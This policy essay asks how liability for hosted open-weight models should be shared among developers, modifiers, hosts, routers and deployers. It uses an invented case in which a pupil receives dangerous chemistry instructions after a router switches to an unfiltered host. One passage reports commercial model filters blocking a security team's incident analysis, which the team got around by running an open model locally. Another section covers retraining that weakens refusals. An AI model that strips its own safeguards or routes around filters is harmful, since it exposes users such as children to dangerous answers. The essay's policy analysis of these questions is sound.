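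Sanctions could force larger hosts of Kimi K3 to end their agreements with Moonshot. A host that downloaded R1 under the MIT license has no continuing relationship with DeepSeek to end, although a broad enough order could forbid use of the model itself. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company but doesn't by itself stop American hosts from serving weights that Z.ai has published.

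The federal government's voluntary safety reviews of new models don't fill the gap either. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the program apparently excludes both Chinese and American open-weight models. Even if it covered them, a review of the developer's release wouldn't show what a host or modifier did to the model later.

The administration's disclosure plan would affect private companies more directly. AsiaOne reports that officials have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, partly to discourage their use without banning it. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb, one of the companies it would cover, says it uses only a limited number of Chinese models and runs them through approved American service providers.

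A notice that names only a model's origin could mislead customers about its safety behavior. Thomson Reuters, the owner of Reuters, also uses Alibaba's Qwen. It says it "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. If a rule required companies to disclose only the model's origin, Thomson Reuters could give the same notice as a company that uses Qwen exactly as Alibaba released it, or one that has removed all the model's refusals.

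## Who should answer for the behavior of a hosted model?

Contracts put most of the responsibility for a hosted model on the deployer, and the law leaves parts of it unassigned. Among people who want to change this, some would give more responsibility to the developer, others would give more to the host or the deployer, and some would make each party responsible for the part it controls.

An invented case helps compare these views. A modifier retrains an open-weight model to remove political censorship, and the training also accidentally weakens its refusals of dangerous chemistry questions. The homework company tests the retrained model through a router, which sends all test requests to Host A. Host A runs an output filter, which the company relies on. One day Host A is down, and the router switches to Host B, which serves the same weights without a filter and never claimed to have one.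 A pupil asks which cleaning products make a toxic gas, gets a full answer, tries it and ends up in the hospital.

Suppose the original model refuses 99% of such questions and the retrained one 95%, and Host A's filter catches 90% of the dangerous answers. Out of 1,000 such questions, this many would get a dangerous answer:

| Weights | With Host A's filter | Without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10 |
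| Retrained | 5 | 50 |

The company could easily have missed the problem in its tests. If it tried 100 of these questions on Host A, it had about a 60% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. The rate of dangerous answers rose tenfold when the router switched to Host B.

### The developer

MacCarthy argues that a company should have to reduce its model's foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta was planning to release the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less rigorously just because anyone will be able to download it.

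Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, makes a similar argument about liability, comparing special treatment for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. The usual reasons for requiring a developer to take care still apply even if giving a model away benefits the public.

Other writers emphasize that a developer can't take a release back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making the release of weights depend on demonstrated safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends more cautious thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers can't monitor or restrict the use of open weights after release. Three of its contributors work for Z.ai, the leading developer that makes GLM-5.2, so they are supporting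 a stricter standard for their own company's releases.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks open weights may carry more risk because of this loss of control, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. He denies wanting a ban and supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it would benefit from rules that slowed its rivals' releases.

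The developer did fairly well in the pupil's case, though. Its model refused 99% of the dangerous questions, and the developer had no say in the retraining or the choice of host. Critics of safety rules for open-weight developers go further and call the rules pointless, because anyone can remove the safeguards.

MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave the safeguards out. The comparison is imperfect, because customers usually fine-tune closed models on the developer's servers, where the developer can check the result. But the rest of the reply is convincing. The retrained model in the example still refuses 95% of the questions, which it probably wouldn't do if the developer had never trained it to refuse. This supports a duty to test and train a model well before release, but not making the developer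 liable for whatever other companies do to the model afterwards.

Developers could also make their safeguards harder to remove. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. If this funding produced models whose refusals survived ordinary retraining, the modifier might have removed the political censorship without changing how the model answered chemistry questions.

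Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from people who want to misuse them. He also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. These are stronger arguments against blocking releases than against requiring tests, since a developer can test a model and still publish it.

### Safe harbors for developers

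A safe harbor protects a company from some legal consequence, usually if it meets certain conditions. Four recent proposals use the idea in quite different ways.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran (2026) points out in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that it is hard to separate a product's design from its use when the user's input helps produce each answer. When a weak safeguard fails, the developer could call it user misconduct and the injured person could call it a design defect. The pupil's case might fall outside the protection, because asking a chemistry question isn't unlawful. The White House framework would also let states keep enforcing their child protection laws.

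An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit when people can sue developers over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect a developer only if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill in April. An injury to one pupil is far below the bill's threshold, so the ordinary rules would apply to her case.

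Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law, which they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. It does not propose protecting them from injury claims. In return, the companies would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. Hosts would get a steady supply of tested American models, but the trade itself would not stop them from changing the models afterwards.

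Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, had earlier raised the idea of a safe harbor for open models based on certification and testing. This kind of safe harbor seems the most useful for hosted models, because lawmakers could tie it to one exact set of weights. A developer would keep its protection for the certified version, and a host could share that protection by serving the version unchanged. Anyone who retrained or quantized the weights would have to test them again or go without protection. The certificate still wouldn't cover the filters around the model, so Host B could have served certified weights and still given the pupil a dangerous answer.

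### The host

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that companies that provide access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. An API provider can see new accounts, payment details, proxy use and request patterns long before a regulator notices a problem. Stout's main example is a developer protecting its own closed model from large-scale copying, but much of the reasoning also applies to a host that sells access to DeepSeek.

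Hosts are also easier to regulate than files. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions are the most likely to survive in court, because American law exempts informational materials from some trade bans and freely published software generally falls outside export controls. MacCarthy points out that people get dangerous weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that an American ban could reach both.

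Export controls can cut off access to a hosted model quickly, but they can also affect users they don't target. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers. A government could shut down an American host's copy of an open-weight model just as fast, but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

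Some proposals would put controls one level lower, at the data centers where hosts rent machines. Bresnick notes that American companies design nearly all the AI chips in data centers, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the cloud market. In June two members of Congress introduced a bill to help cloud providers flag suspicious behavior and report misuse by America's adversaries (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole*, 2026). The bill is meant to keep the Chinese government from using American chips through the cloud. A data center that only rents out machines typically knows who its tenant is but doesn't read the tenant's prompts, so it could cut off Host B but probably couldn't tell that Host B had no filter.

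Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Trump administration has also reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability based only on a model's origin would give hosts no reason to add filters, because their precautions wouldn't affect whether they were liable. Sharma argues that governments can't embargo weights as they can equipment, and favors inspecting open and closed models alike.

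Most of this reasoning concerns deliberate misuse, and the pupil wasn't misusing anything. She asked one question through an account that served thousands of ordinary pupils, and the pattern of requests would not have looked suspicious. The homework company's account was also with the router, so Host B may not have seen the account and payment details that Stout has in mind. The better argument for holding Host B responsible is that it knew it had no filter and could easily have said so.

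Critics often object that duties on hosts will drive users to run models themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that restricting access may move risk into unsupervised settings, and proposes hardware-level governance instead. As with uncensored models, this shift is more plausible for small models than for the largest ones. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 20 data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

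That barrier may not last. A commenter on Hugging Face's account of its break-in says that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers can run GLM-5.2. Users can also switch to a foreign host with fewer rules, which takes much less effort than buying hardware. MacCarthy concedes that offshore companies are the real enforcement problem. How many users leave will depend on what hosts are required to do. Security teams would have a strong reason to leave if every host had to block all discussion of malicious code, but a homework company would have no reason to buy 20 chips just because hosts had to list their filters.

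### The deployer, and the Hugging Face break-in

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and the permissions an AI agent receives. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software that lets a model run code or open files. Deployers usually make these choices, and they also know who the users are, but neither Ghosh nor Foerster said that deployers should bear all the responsibility.

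The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models in July 2026 is probably the best argument for letting users choose their safeguards. The attack began with a malicious dataset and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands.

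*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the filters on two commercial models, Claude Opus and Fable, blocked these requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, which referred to stolen passwords and keys, inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model got even more attention than the attack.

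The filters targeted the right kind of content, but they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face could, because it knew whose systems had been attacked. Microsoft (2026) and more than 230 other companies and organizations argue more generally in an open letter that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to those of attackers, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

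Hugging Face says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. A hosted service could also give verified security teams a version with looser filters. Foerster says some providers already do this for defensive research, although academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

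The episode supports user control, but the situation was rather special. Hugging Face chose the model, ran it and would have suffered if the analysis had gone wrong. It also had experts who could judge the answers. The pupil had none of these advantages, so the homework company had to make the choices for her.

The company can fairly object that it had no way of knowing Host B lacked a filter, since a router may list each host's price and precision but not its filters. Even so, the company could have restricted its requests to Host A and accepted that the helper would sometimes be unavailable. It could also have run a filter in its own app, which would work whichever host the router chose. A filter as good as Host A's would have reduced dangerous answers at Host B from 50 per 1,000 questions to 5.

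It is reasonable to expect a company with young users to run its own filter, and to hold it partly responsible if it doesn't. It is less reasonable to expect a small company to discover how retraining changed a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Filters can't correct political slant, so the deployer depends much more on the developer and the modifier to address it.

### Each party for its own layer

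Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) makes the fullest case for dividing responsibility. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, would make developers responsible for testing and release decisions, and distributors for the origin and integrity of the files. Companies that build products would answer for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. American law already divides responsibility for drinking and driving this way. Carmakers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need a license, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk person who later hurts someone.

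Buytaert would let governments block a model's release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause and blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

The list of duties leaves out the parties most relevant to the pupil's case. It includes sites that distribute weights, but not companies that host models for others or routers that choose among those hosts. The principle still covers both, because a host controls its filters and what it tells customers about them, and a router controls which hosts it uses as substitutes.

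Holding each party responsible for what it *changed* works less well. Host B never had a filter, so nobody removed one. The changes also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with the original model behind Host A's filter, the pupil's setup gives 49 more dangerous answers per 1,000 questions. Retraining alone would have added 4, and losing the filter alone would have added 9. The other 36 come from the combination.

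One way to divide the total is to average each change's effect over the two possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value. Retraining adds 4 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 22. The missing filter adds 9 if it comes first and 45 if it comes second, for an average of 27. This gives a definite answer, but somebody would have to test all four combinations and would still have to divide the 27 among Host B, the router and the homework company.

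Sharing a duty can also mean that nobody performs it. Suppose that checking every host for a filter would cost $10,000 a year and prevent injuries with an expected cost of $24,000. If a party bears a share $s$ of the loss $L$, and the precaution costs $c$, the party has a financial reason to pay for it only if

$$sL > c.$$

The check would cost $10,000 and prevent an expected loss of $24,000. If the host, the router and the deployer each bear a third of that loss, each expects to lose only $8,000, so none of them pays for the check, although any one of them could have prevented the whole loss. If one party bore the full loss, it would pay for the check.

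Defenders of the layered approach can reply that responsibility can be divided among several parties by assigning each duty to one of them, and whoever neglects its duty can bear the resulting loss. Only the host knows for certain which filters it runs, so it should publish a list of them. The router should let customers require a filter, as OpenRouter lets them require a certain precision. The deployer should decide whether its users need one. If the homework company had been able to require a filter, the pupil would have gotten an error message when Host A went down.

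The modifier would be responsible for reporting how its training changed the model's refusals. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that today's model cards can convey information but can't allocate responsibility. It proposes a "safety card" that lists the model's ancestry, the origin of its safety training and the results of safety tests, backed by clearer use policies and licenses. If the homework company had seen a card showing that refusals had fallen from 99% to 95%, it would have known that it was relying more on the filter.

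Even if everyone did their part, 5 in 1,000 dangerous questions would still get through Host A's filter, and a pupil might get hurt though no one had been careless. If responsibility were divided by fault, that pupil would get no compensation. The homework company is probably the best one to pay, because it chose to offer the model to children and can include the cost of insurance in its price. It could reasonably demand the money back from a host or modifier that had hidden a change.
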